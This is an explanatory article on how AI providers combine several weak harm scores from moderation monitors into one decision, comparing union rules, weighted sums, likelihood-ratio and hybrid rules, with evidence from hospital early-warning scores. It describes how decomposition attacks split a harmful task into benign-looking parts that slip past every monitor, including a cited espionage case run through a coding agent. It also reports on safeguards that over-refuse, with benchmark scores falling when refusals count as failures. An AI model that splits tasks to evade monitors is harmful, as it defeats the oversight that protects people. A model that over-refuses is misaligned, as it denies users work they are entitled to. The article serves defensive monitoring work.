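# Combining several weak harm signals into one safety decision

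## How can content pass every safety check and still be harmful?

Companies that offer AI models to the public run automatic checks on what users ask and what the models answer. Most of these checks produce a score, and many systems produce several scores for the same activity: one for violence, one for fraud, one for the latest message, one for the account's recent history. The operator needs a rule for using those scores to decide whether to allow the content, block it or send it to a human reviewer. The simplest rule compares each score with its own limit and acts if any score reaches its limit. This rule misses harm that is spread thinly enough to stay under every limit. Adding the scores together before deciding catches some of that harm but causes more false alarms. Some harm still gets through because the separate scores sometimes don't reflect it at all.

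### Monitors, scores and thresholds

A monitor scores how harmful content or actions look. It can be a classifier, a probe (a small classifier that works on a model's internal activity) or a language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it receives, when it gives a score, and how it computes the score. In the paper's experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10 and is the average of several readings. A monitor that receives one message at a time cannot take earlier messages into account, however good its scoring is.

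The threshold is the score at or above which the system acts. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items the system flags, and the detection rate (also called recall or power) is the share of harmful items it flags. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-weight classifier for reviewing logged conversations, and its results provide realistic values for both rates. With a threshold that let it flag at most 5% of harmless requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful ones. The table applies those two rates to an invented stream of 100,000 requests, of which 1 in 100 is harmful.

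| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 786 | 214 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

The detection rate is 786 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and the false-positive rate is 4,950 out of 99,000 harmless ones. Because harmless requests are so much more common, they account for 4,950 of the 5,736 flags, and their share of the flags would be even larger if misuse were rarer than 1 in 100. Pramod and colleagues therefore treat the false-positive rate as a budget. An operator can stop or escalate only a small fraction of ordinary traffic, so a detection rate means little until one knows how much of that budget it used.

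### What a moderation service returns

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint checks text or images that developers send to it. The developer guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 harm categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. For each item, the endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes/no flag for every category, plus one overall yes/no value named "flagged". In the guide's example, a single frame of a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not, and no other category scores above about 0.002. The overall value is yes because OpenAI's technical reference for the endpoint, *Moderations*, defines it as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged".

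OpenAI recommends using the overall flag for a first-pass decision and the category scores for logging, routing and human-review queues. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that custom rules built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. OpenAI leaves developers to decide how to combine scores across categories.

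According to *How to use the moderation API* (2024), OpenAI chose the thresholds behind its flags to balance precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of harmful content that is flagged) for its own uses. OpenAI advises developers to build a labelled test set, count false positives and false negatives, and decide how many of each to tolerate. A creative-writing platform, for instance, might set higher thresholds on some sensitive topics.

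Whether it makes sense to add these scores depends partly on their calibration and on the model's performance in each category. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the scores are calibrated and now represent more accurately the probability that content violates the relevant policy. If the calibration were perfect, about six in ten items scoring 0.6 for harassment would be harassment. But the model performs better in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that spread may only reflect how rare each category was in the test data, since rarity lowers AUPRC, but it is still a reason not to assume that a score of 0.6 is equally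 reliable in every category.

### The union rule and the weighted sum

OpenAI's overall flag follows a union rule, which flags content if any one score reaches its own threshold. When all the thresholds are equal, this is the same as checking the highest score. The rule is common. Ovalle and colleagues flag an item when any of 14 category scores is at least 0.5. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a software wrapper that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds 0.5. Microsoft likewise has customers set a separate severity threshold for each harm category.

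A weighted sum works differently. The system multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with one threshold:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T

Here the s values are the scores, the w values are weights that the operator chooses, and T is the threshold for the total.

Suppose a message scores 0.6 in each of three categories, and each category has a threshold of 0.7. Under a union rule the message passes, because no score reaches its threshold. Under a weighted sum with every weight at 1 and a threshold T of 1.5, the total is 1.8 and the system flags it. A message with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 totals 0.8 and passes under both rules. But the weighted sum can miss a message with one high score. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 total only 1.1, so the message passes, although the union rule would have flagged it for the 0.9.

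The sub-threshold gap is the set of harmful cases that pass because every separate score stays below its threshold. When a message passes with three scores of 0.6, each a calibrated probability that it violates a different policy, the chance that it violates at least one depends on how much the scores overlap. If the three violations are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always occur together, it is only 60%, because the second and third scores add no information.

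Adding scores together also requires scores that take middle values, which not every monitor supplies. Ovalle and colleagues compared their Iris classifier with general-purpose reasoning models prompted with the safety policy, and found that those models' scores cluster near 0 or 1. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was almost as accurate as Iris on requests when each used its default decision. But when false positives were limited to 5%, it caught 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris caught 78.6%. Scores clustered at the extremes leave little room to tune a threshold, and presumably make a weighted sum less useful too.

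### Faint signals and absent signals

Harmful content can pass every check because its signals are faint or because they are absent, and both cases belong to the sub-threshold gap. The message with three scores of 0.6 has faint signals. Each score is raised, but not enough to fail a check. Harmless content seldom has three raised scores at once, so combining the scores can catch the message. Signals are absent when a harmful project is split into three parts that score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, as everyday requests do. No choice of weights will lift the project's total above the totals for ordinary traffic. To catch it, the system has to change what a monitor receives as input, for example by joint reading, in which one monitor receives all the parts together.

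The best-known way for harmful content to pass every check is a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues formally define it as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal although no single request does. The definition doesn't depend on how a monitor scores each request. A request that accomplishes nothing harmful on its own can still contain a phrase that raises the monitor's score, so a decomposition attack may leave faint signals or none.

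Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied systems in which several AI agents each contribute a fragment and the harm appears only when the fragments are combined. In one experiment they used the trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents. When they only split the attack, the detector still ranked attack fragments above harmless text 82 to 84% of the time. When they also removed the telltale features from each fragment, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. They also proved that a detector that sees only one fragment cannot beat chance when the fragments are statistically indistinguishable from harmless ones. Their main experiments used computer code split into three fragments, so it is less clear how often telltale features can be removed this thoroughly from harmful content written in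 ordinary prose.

For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav wrote a larger set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. They had a language model divide each task into about six parts, then showed each part on its own to three guard models (language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe). The guard models labelled about 97% of the parts benign. Even if every flagged part had come from a different task, a union rule over the parts would have caught at most about a fifth of the tasks. The result doesn't show whether adding scores would have helped, because the guard models gave only labels, and a part labelled benign might have scored close to zero or just under the cut-off. The researchers also designed the parts to look innocent, so the 97% measures what a deliberate attacker can manage, not how common such attacks are. They cite a real case from November 2025,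 an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke a cyberattack into phases and subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Where the scores come apart

A system that scores content by category can give a harmful message several weak scores instead of one strong one. A message to a schoolmate might contain a mild insult, a vague threat and a hint that nobody would miss the recipient. The scores for harassment, threats and self-harm could all be middling, even though a teacher would recognise the message as bullying.

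The same can happen across monitors. Say one monitor reads the user's request, another reads the model's draft answer and a third is a probe on the model's internal activity. Someone asks for a letter in a bank's name that urges customers to confirm their details. Each monitor might return only a slightly raised score.

Harm in a conversation can be spread over several turns. A user might ask when a named neighbour usually leaves for work, a few messages later which gym the neighbour goes to, and later still whether the house is empty at weekends. Any one of these questions could come from a friend planning a surprise party.

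Finally, harm can be spread across sessions or accounts. If forty accounts each ask for one cheerful review of the same restaurant, the reviews together make up a fake-review campaign, even though each one is harmless by itself.

What a combined score can do depends on whether the harm is split across categories and monitors or across turns and accounts. Each score for the bullying message was based on the whole message, and only the verdict was divided. In the neighbour and restaurant examples, the content itself is divided, and perhaps no monitor ever received all of it. Absent signals are therefore mostly a danger when harm is spread across turns, sessions or accounts. For example, none of the restaurant reviews gives a monitor any reason to score it above zero.

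### Why not lower every threshold?

Lowering the three thresholds from 0.7 to 0.6 would catch the message in the example but miss the next one, at 0.55, and each reduction would also flag more harmless content that scores moderately on a single point. A developer in Brazil described one such false positive on OpenAI's forum, in *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*. A customer had written in Portuguese that the time clock had failed to register some employees. The endpoint flagged the sentence for violence with a score of 35.6%, most likely, the developer thought, because the verb for clocking in also means to beat. The developer's remedy was to raise the threshold and block only scores above 50%. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a word with two meanings can push an innocent sentence into the middle range, where lower thresholds would begin to flag content.

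The trade-off also appears in tests on real failures. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of incidents involving language-model applications, compares moderation systems. Commercial services, including OpenAI's, had low false-positive rates but detected only 10 to 50% of the unsafe conversations. Several specialised guard systems had moderate detection rates but substantially more false positives.

AI companies have recently accepted more false positives in the areas that worry them most. Anthropic calls the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This is a harsh way to count, since Anthropic tells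 developers to send blocked requests to a second model, which may well answer them. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and the company concedes that they "can create friction for benign users". For its later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, Anthropic is tuning its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests, and it also considers signals about how far it can trust an account.

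Under a union rule, false positives also increase with the number of scores, because each extra score gives harmless content another chance to cross a threshold. Lowering the thresholds doesn't help where signals are absent, because the parts of the harmful project score the same as ordinary requests. A threshold low enough to flag those parts flags ordinary requests at the same rate.

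## Is it better to flag on any one score or on the total?

The better rule depends on how the harm affects the scores. At the same false-positive rate, flagging on the total detects far more of the harm that raises many scores a little, while flagging on any one score (the union rule) detects far more of the harm that raises one score a lot. An operator who doesn't know which to expect can run both rules together, with stricter thresholds to keep the false-positive rate the same, and lose fairly little detection in either case.

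### The likelihood-ratio rule

Suppose 10% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones score between 0.55 and 0.65 on some monitor. A score in that range is five times as likely for a harmful message as for a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is 5. A score is evidence of harm if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against harm if its ratio is below 1.

A whole set of scores also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that combination from harmful content divided by the probability of seeing it from harmless content. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that a rule that flags content when this ratio is high enough will detect at least as much harm as any other rule with the same false-positive rate.

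In the proof, a rule is a choice of which combinations of scores to flag. Each combination occurs in some share of harmful content and some share of harmless content, and the first share divided by the second is its likelihood ratio. An operator who may flag 1% of harmless content should start with the combinations that have the highest ratios and continue until the 1% is used up. Any other rule leaves out some combination with a higher ratio while including one with a lower ratio, and swapping the two in amounts that keep the share of harmless content flagged the same would raise detection.

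The rule becomes simple when the scores are independent. This means that among harmful messages one score tells nothing about the others, and that the same holds among harmless messages. Probabilities then multiply, and so do likelihood ratios. Three scores with a ratio of 5 each have a joint ratio of 125. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log LR(s₁, …, sₙ) = log LR(s₁) + … + log LR(sₙ)

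So for independent scores the ideal rule is a sum, but a sum of log likelihood ratios and not of the raw scores. (Monitors that react to the same features aren't independent, and adding their log ratios counts some of the evidence twice.)

Raw scores and log likelihood ratios can differ greatly as measures of evidence. Suppose several monitors each give a calibrated estimate of the probability that a message is harmful, and 1% of messages are harmful. A score of p then has a likelihood ratio of 99 × p/(1 − p). A score of 0.1 is evidence of harm because it is ten times the base rate, and its ratio is 11. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.19 roughly doubles the ratio, to about 23. Raising it by the same amount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the ratio by 11, from 891 to 9,801. A sum of raw scores counts both increases equally, which is one reason a message can pass even when one monitor's score is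 close to 1.

The ideal rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how harmful content scores. Operators can measure how harmless traffic scores because there is plenty of it. Harmful content is rarer and more varied, and the people who produce it change their methods. Operators therefore have to guess how it will score, and how well the rule works depends heavily on that guess.

### Ten monitors and two patterns of harm

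In this example, a system has ten independent monitors and is allowed to flag 1% of harmless content. Each monitor's scores on harmless content follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the rule adds the ten scores, the total for harmless content has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. A normally distributed total is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so a threshold of 2.33 × 3.16, or about 7.36, flags 1% of harmless content.

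Under a union rule, each monitor has to flag so rarely that the ten together flag only 1% of harmless content. If each monitor passes a share q of harmless content, the share that all ten pass is q¹⁰. This must equal 0.99, so q is about 0.9990. Each monitor can then flag about one harmless item in 1,000, which puts its threshold at 3.09.

Now suppose that harm raises all ten scores by 1. The total's average rises to 10, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, so the total detects 80% of the harm. Under the union rule, each score now averages 1 but still has to reach 3.09, which happens 1.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten scores reaches 3.09 is 1 − 0.9816¹⁰, or 17%.

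The total is the best rule for this pattern. When harm raises a normally distributed score by μ, the log likelihood ratio of a score s is μs − μ²/2. With μ = 1 for all ten monitors, the log ratios add up to the total minus 5, so ranking content by its total is the same as ranking it by its likelihood ratio. No rule with a 1% false-positive rate can therefore detect more than the total's 80%. If harm raises some monitors' scores more than others, the same formula implies weighting each score in proportion to its monitor's μ.

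In the second pattern, harm raises one score by 4 and leaves the other nine unchanged. The total's average rises only to 4, far below its threshold of 7.36, so the total detects just 14% of harmful cases. The nine unaffected monitors add random variation to the total but no information. The union rule detects 82%, nearly all through the affected monitor, whose average score of 4 is above its threshold of 3.09.

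If the operator knew in advance which monitor would react, a threshold of 2.33 on that monitor alone would detect 95%. Without that knowledge, the detection rate is 13 percentage points lower, and another rule is unlikely to recover much of the difference. When each of the ten monitors is equally likely to be the affected one, the ideal rule sums e⁴ˢ over all the scores, where s is a monitor's score. A score one unit higher adds about 55 times as much to the sum, so the highest score largely determines the outcome, as it does under a union rule.

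Plenty of harm will fall between the two patterns. If it raises three of the ten scores by 2, the sum detects 33% and the union rule 36%, so both miss about two thirds. Adding only the three affected scores would detect 87%. For harm of this kind, finding out which monitors respond to it helps much more than choosing the better of the two rules.

### The hybrid rule

A hybrid rule flags content if any single score is very high or if the sum is high. The simplest version splits the allowed false-positive rate equally between the two tests. In the example, each test is allowed to flag 0.5% of harmless content, which raises the threshold for the sum from 7.36 to 8.15 and the threshold for each monitor from 3.09 to 3.29. Together, the tests flag at most 1% of harmless content, and slightly less in practice because some harmless items are flagged by both.

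The hybrid detects at least as much as either half does alone, which gives the minimum figures in the table.

| Rule, flagging at most 1% of harmless content | All ten scores raised by 1 | One score raised by 4 | Three scores raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80% | 14% | 33% |
| Union rule | 17% | 82% | 36% |
| Hybrid, budget split evenly | at least 72% | at least 76% | at least 27% |

The hybrid is at most 8 percentage points worse than the better of the two simple rules when harm is spread out, and at most 6 points worse when it is concentrated. It is better than the worse rule by at least 55 and 62 points, respectively. An operator who can't predict the pattern can therefore use the hybrid to avoid a large loss by accepting a small one, though it offers no particular advantage for the harm in the last column.

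An operator who mostly expects spread-out harm could split the false-alarm budget unevenly, giving 0.9% to the sum and 0.1% to the single-score test. The hybrid then detects at least 79% of the spread-out harm, almost as much as the sum alone, and at least 61% of the concentrated harm. A single-score test causes few false alarms if its threshold is very high, but it can use up most of the budget if the threshold is too low.

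If each half flags at most 0.5% of real harmless traffic, the two together flag at most 1%, regardless of how the scores are related. The detection figures, though, depend on the monitors being independent.

### Why averaging doesn't close the gap

If the threshold stays the same, averaging the scores catches nothing that the union rule misses. Averaging can seem like a natural compromise because it uses every score and keeps the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

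If every score is below a threshold T, their average is also below T. So whenever the average reaches T, at least one score has reached it too, and the union rule has already flagged the content. The same is true of any weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Such an average raises fewer false alarms than the union rule, but it still misses all harmful content whose scores are all below T.

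*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes this ceiling in software that screens conversations with AI models. A conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 averages 0.5, whether it has one turn or twenty. Corll wrote nine multi-turn attacks and scored them with an average that gave later turns more weight. Five of them matched the software's patterns on every user turn but still averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, below a threshold of 0.7.

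In the ten-monitor example, harm that raises every score by 1 also raises the average to 1. If the operator compared that average with the union rule's threshold of 3.09, the system would detect only about 2 in 100 billion harmful cases.

If the number of scores is fixed, recalibrating the threshold fixes the problem. The average of ten scores is their sum divided by ten, so comparing it with 0.736 is the same as comparing the sum with 7.36, and detection returns to 80%. The message from the previous section that scored 0.6 in three categories is flagged if the threshold for its average is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

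The threshold needs recalibrating whenever the number of scores changes. Averages of many scores vary less than averages of a few, so the threshold that flags 1% of harmless content falls as scores are added, from 0.74 with ten scores to 0.37 with forty. If harm raises each of forty scores by 0.5, the system detects 80% of harmful content with the 0.37 threshold, but only 7% with the old threshold of 0.74.

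When the number of scores keeps growing, a running sum is more natural. But raw scores between 0 and 1 never lower the sum, so a long, innocent conversation will eventually reach any fixed threshold. Log likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they are negative on average for harmless content. In the example, the sum falls by an average of 0.5 for each harmless score and rises by an average of 0.5 for each harmful one. Long conversations also raise other questions, such as how quickly older scores should lose weight.

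### What statisticians found about combining tests

Statisticians faced the same choice long before AI monitoring, when they used p-values to combine the results of several experiments. For a monitor, the p-value of a score is the share of harmless content that scores at least as high. If 1% of harmless content scores at least as high, the p-value is 0.01. P-values make scores from monitors with different scales comparable, and an operator can compute them from harmless traffic alone.

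In the early 1930s L. H. C. Tippett proposed judging a set of tests by its smallest p-value. This is a union rule in which every monitor has the same false-positive rate. Ronald Fisher proposed adding the logarithms of the p-values. If n independent p-values all come from harmless content, then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so the operator can look up how unusual the total is.

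The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same content. If three monitors all return a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.006, while Tippett's gives 0.14. A system allowed to flag 1% of harmless content would therefore flag this case under Fisher's method but not under Tippett's. If the three p-values are instead 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5, Tippett's method gives 0.003 and the system flags the case. Fisher's gives 0.011, just above the 1% limit, so the case passes.

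A third method, Stouffer's, converts each p-value into a z-score and adds the z-scores. In the ten-monitor example, this is the same as the plain sum. Fisher's method falls between the sum and the union rule in that example, detecting about 73% of the harm that raises every score by 1 and about 55% of the harm that raises one score by 4. The even hybrid detects about as much of the first kind of harm and much more of the second.

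Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved that no method of combining independent tests is best in general, so the choice should depend on the kinds of tests involved. Birnbaum also showed that for every method that meets one condition, there is some pattern of harm against which no other method does better. The condition is that if the method flags a set of p-values, it must also flag any set in which each p-value is as small or smaller.

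In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) treated each method as a likelihood-ratio test to work out which pattern of harm it detects best. Stouffer's method is best when the underlying scores are normal and harm shifts them all equally. Fisher's is best when harm makes p-values pile up steeply near zero. Tippett's is exactly optimal only in an odd case where one p-value is surprisingly small and the others are random, except that none can be smaller than it, so they find it "very difficult to justify in practice".

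That verdict seems too harsh for monitoring. Birnbaum had found that both Fisher's and Tippett's methods have an optimal property for one common testing problem. A rule can also be close to optimal without meeting the exact conditions for optimality. For example, the union rule is close to optimal when harm raises one score out of ten and we don't know which one.

Simulations by Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show how badly a method can perform when it doesn't suit the effect being tested. They combined up to 100 tests of one type and compared six methods. When the effect made the test statistics larger than expected, Fisher's method did best, and a method by Karl Pearson, which is most sensitive to the largest p-value, did considerably worse. When they reversed the two hypotheses, so that the statistics came out smaller than expected, Pearson's method did best, Fisher's did poorly and Tippett's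 could hardly detect the effect. So when one rule beats another on a benchmark of harmful content, the reason may be the pattern of harm in that benchmark more than the rule being better in general.

The methods also treat reassuring scores differently. Suppose one monitor returns the most alarming p-value possible, 0, and another returns the most reassuring, 1. Fisher's and Tippett's methods give a combined p-value of 0 and flag the content. Stouffer's gives 0.5 because the two scores cancel. A very low score on one monitor can therefore offset a very high score on another in a plain sum, which is another reason to keep a separate test for extreme scores.

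### Evidence from hospital early-warning scores

The largest practical comparisons of the two rules come from hospitals. Nurses regularly measure vital signs to find patients who are about to deteriorate. Some hospitals call an emergency team when any one sign is extreme, which is a union rule. Others give points for each sign and act on the total.

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now NEWS2, which flags patients on either their total score or a high score on any one sign. Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature each receive 0 to 3 points, depending on how abnormal they are. A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more, so the highest possible total is 20. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team that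 includes critical-care staff at 7 or more. A score of 3 on any single sign also triggers a response, even when the total is below 5.

The single-sign trigger began as a precaution. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the group that designed the original score worried that staff might ignore one extreme reading when the total was low. In that 2012 version, a score of 3 on any one sign counted as much as a total of 5.

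Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, tested that decision on 942,887 sets of vital signs from a hospital trust in Portsmouth. They looked for deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours. Acting only on totals of 5 or more would have produced 220 calls to a doctor per day and given warning of 93.6% of these events. Adding the single-sign trigger would have produced 307 calls per day and given warning of 96.3%. The extra 87 calls a day would have found one more patient about every eleven days, which is close to 1,000 calls per additional patient, compared with about 74 calls per patient using the total alone.

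The points behaved much like log likelihood ratios. Jarvis and colleagues found that each extra point in the total roughly doubled the risk, and points can sensibly be added when each one multiplies the odds by a constant factor. How a patient reached a given total mattered little. Among patients with a total of 3, those with a single 3 had about 25% of the risk (measured as odds) of patients with a total of 5, while those with several milder abnormalities had about 20%. The risk was higher with a single 3, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

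*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study in a respiratory unit, found a clearer difference between patients with the same total. Those with at least one sign scoring 3 had a higher risk of escalation than those with only milder abnormalities, mainly at totals of 5 or less. An extreme sign may therefore deserve somewhat more weight than its three points, though in Portsmouth it deserved a much weaker response than a total of 5.

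Later studies in other hospitals confirm that the single-sign trigger adds many alerts and improves detection modestly. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) analysed the first score of each day for patients in Birmingham. *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions Using Patterns of National Early Warning Scores* (Forster, McKeever and colleagues) studied respiratory patients in Nottingham. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) followed 511 frail older patients in Belgium.

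| Study | Alerts, total of 5 or more | Alerts, with single 3 added | Detection, total of 5 or more | Detection, with single 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 220 a day | 307 a day | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 | 21,833 | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| Forster and colleagues | 32 per death detected | 38 per death detected | 87% | 89% |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 523 | 879 | 30.3% | 35.7% |

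The detection rates vary so much between studies partly because the researchers counted different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the Portsmouth figure, the score counts as detecting an event if any reading in the last 24 hours would have led to a call, while the Birmingham figure uses one reading a day. The Belgian study counted urgent treatments as well as deaths and transfers.

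Even within a row, the comparison isn't quite fair to the single-sign trigger, because the hybrid raises more alerts than the total alone. The Birmingham data allow a fairer test because they also include results for acting on totals of 4 or more. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 adds 12,691 alerts and catches 50 more events, or about 254 alerts per event. Adding the single-sign trigger instead adds 8,040 alerts and catches 20 more events, or about 402 per event. Interpolating between the two thresholds suggests that, with the same number of alerts as the hybrid, the total alone would have caught about 300 of the 580 events. The hybrid caught 288, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

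Pure union rules, which flag when any one sign meets its criterion, do worse than the total. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, applied 44 sets of single-sign criteria to 2,245,778 sets of vital signs, again from Portsmouth. The most sensitive set of criteria detected 71.2% of events and the least sensitive 19.6%. All 44 needed more calls than NEWS did when its threshold was set to detect the same share of events.

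This is strong evidence about patients, with two reservations. The 44 sets came from hospitals' existing practice, and nobody had tuned their cut-offs to this data, so a well-tuned union rule might have done better. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop the score that NEWS is based on. The result carries over to AI monitoring only where harm behaves like illness. Smith and colleagues suggest that the total does well because many diseases subtly disturb several vital signs at once, which favours a sum. Misuse of an AI model may or may not follow that pattern, and people misusing a model, unlike patients, may deliberately keep a signal just under its threshold.

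A few studies favour single signs. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) report that a single-sign system at a hospital in Illinois outperformed NEWS, partly because of "a lower activation threshold", according to the paper's title. A system that triggers more readily should find more patients, so this is little evidence about which rule would be better if both raised the same number of alerts. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system* had mixed results in 1,586 emergency patients whom staff had already sorted into the two most urgent groups. The single-sign system had the strongest association with death and with critical care in the emergency department, while a NEWS2 total above 4 had the strongest association with admission to intensive care. Neither predicted any of these outcomes well.

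The Portsmouth findings led to a change in NEWS2, so a single 3 no longer has the same weight as a total of 5. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse responds to a single 3 by informing the patient's own medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate. A total of 5 leads directly to a request for urgent assessment. Baeyens and colleagues go further and recommend that the first response to a single 3 be an immediate recheck of all the vital signs.

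Jarvis and colleagues suggested instead keeping a single-sign trigger that leads straight to escalation, but only for readings more extreme than those that now score 3. Only one sign in their data, a temperature of 35.0°C or less, carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. The ten-monitor example supports the same approach, because a single-score test that used a tenth of the false-alarm budget still caught at least 61% of the concentrated harm. NEWS points alone can't provide such a test because they stop at 3, so a reading just past the cut-off gets the same score as one that suggests imminent death. A hospital that wants to tell them apart has to use the original measurements.

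## How should scores for different harm categories be combined?

Combining category scores takes more care than combining vital signs into a hospital score. The same few words may raise several category scores, a miss in one category can do far more harm than a miss in another, and harmless writing about war, crime or illness can raise many scores together. An operator can handle the first two problems by choosing suitable weights. Harmless writing is harder to handle, and no published test seems to have measured how many false alarms it causes when category scores are added together.

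### Overlapping categories

Some harm categories contain others. OpenAI's moderation endpoint gives one score for hate and another for hate that involves violence or serious harm, and anything in the second also belongs in the first. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which introduces a multilingual moderation tool, treats the two as levels 1 and 2 of a single hate category. It also maps OpenAI's violence and graphic violence categories to one category.

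Other categories share vocabulary, so a threat against a religious group can raise the scores for hate, threatening hate, harassment, threatening harassment and violence. If each of these five scores is 0.3, they add up to 1.5 and reach the threshold for the total in the first weighted-sum example, even though there is only one threat.

Such overlap is common in test data. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine public safety datasets, with human reviewers settling the cases where three language models disagreed. Of the unsafe conversations, 35% fell into more than one of 15 harm categories. The share would have been higher if the researchers hadn't first merged categories that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

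When scores are correlated, their sum detects much less harm at the same false-positive rate. The ten-monitor example in the previous section assumed independence, but suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3, among harmless and harmful content alike. The total for harmless content still averages 0, but its standard deviation rises from 3.16 to √(10 + 90 × 0.3), or 6.08. The old threshold of 7.36 now flags 11% of harmless content instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to 14.15 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but detection of harm that raises every score by 1 falls from 80% to 25%. No other rule using the same ten scores could detect more of this harm at that false-positive rate, because a threshold on the total is still the likelihood-ratio rule.

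An operator should set the threshold for the total score by measuring totals on real harmless traffic, since a calculation that assumes the categories are independent can be wrong by a factor of ten. It may also help to add only the highest score from each family of related categories.

### Weighting categories by cost

A fraud score and a self-harm score estimate two different facts, unlike scores from ten monitors that all estimate whether a message is harmful. The operator may also care much more about one of these harms than the other.

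Suppose the operator assigns a cost c to letting through a violation of each category, and the scores p are calibrated probabilities. The expected cost of letting the message through is then:

c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

The expected loss from allowing a message is the sum of the probabilities of each category of harm, weighted by the loss each harm would cause. The operator should block the message if this sum exceeds the expected loss from blocking it. Correlation between the categories doesn't affect the sum, because expected values add even when the events are related.

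When one category contains another, the narrower one's weight should reflect only the extra harm. If letting through a hateful message does 1 unit of harm and letting through a threatening hateful message does 5, the weight for threatening hate should be 4, because the hate score already accounts for the other 1. With scores of 0.6 for hate and 0.3 for threatening hate, the expected harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.8. A weight of 5 would give 2.1 because it counts part of the harm twice.

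Combining scores into a total depends on good calibration in every category. The total also doesn't show which category raised it, and that can matter for the response. For example, a high self-harm score might call for a helpline number, while a high fraud score might call for a block.

### R²-Guard

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) builds the relations between categories into the calculation. It starts with existing classifiers, which supply a probability for each category and a direct probability that the content is unsafe. It then applies two kinds of weighted logical rules. Direct rules link a category to the unsafe label, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", and indirect rules link one category to another, as in "self-harm instructions implies self-harm".

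The system considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the categories and "unsafe" true or false. It gives each world a factor:

F(world) = (product of the probabilities of its true and false values) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability is the share of the total that comes from worlds in which the content is unsafe:

P(unsafe) = (sum of F over the unsafe worlds) ÷ (sum of F over all worlds)

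Suppose categories A and B each score 0.4, and the direct unsafe score is also 0.4. The rules "A implies unsafe" and "B implies unsafe" each have a weight of 2. Every unsafe world satisfies both rules, so they multiply its probability by e⁴. A safe world breaks one rule for each category that is true in it.

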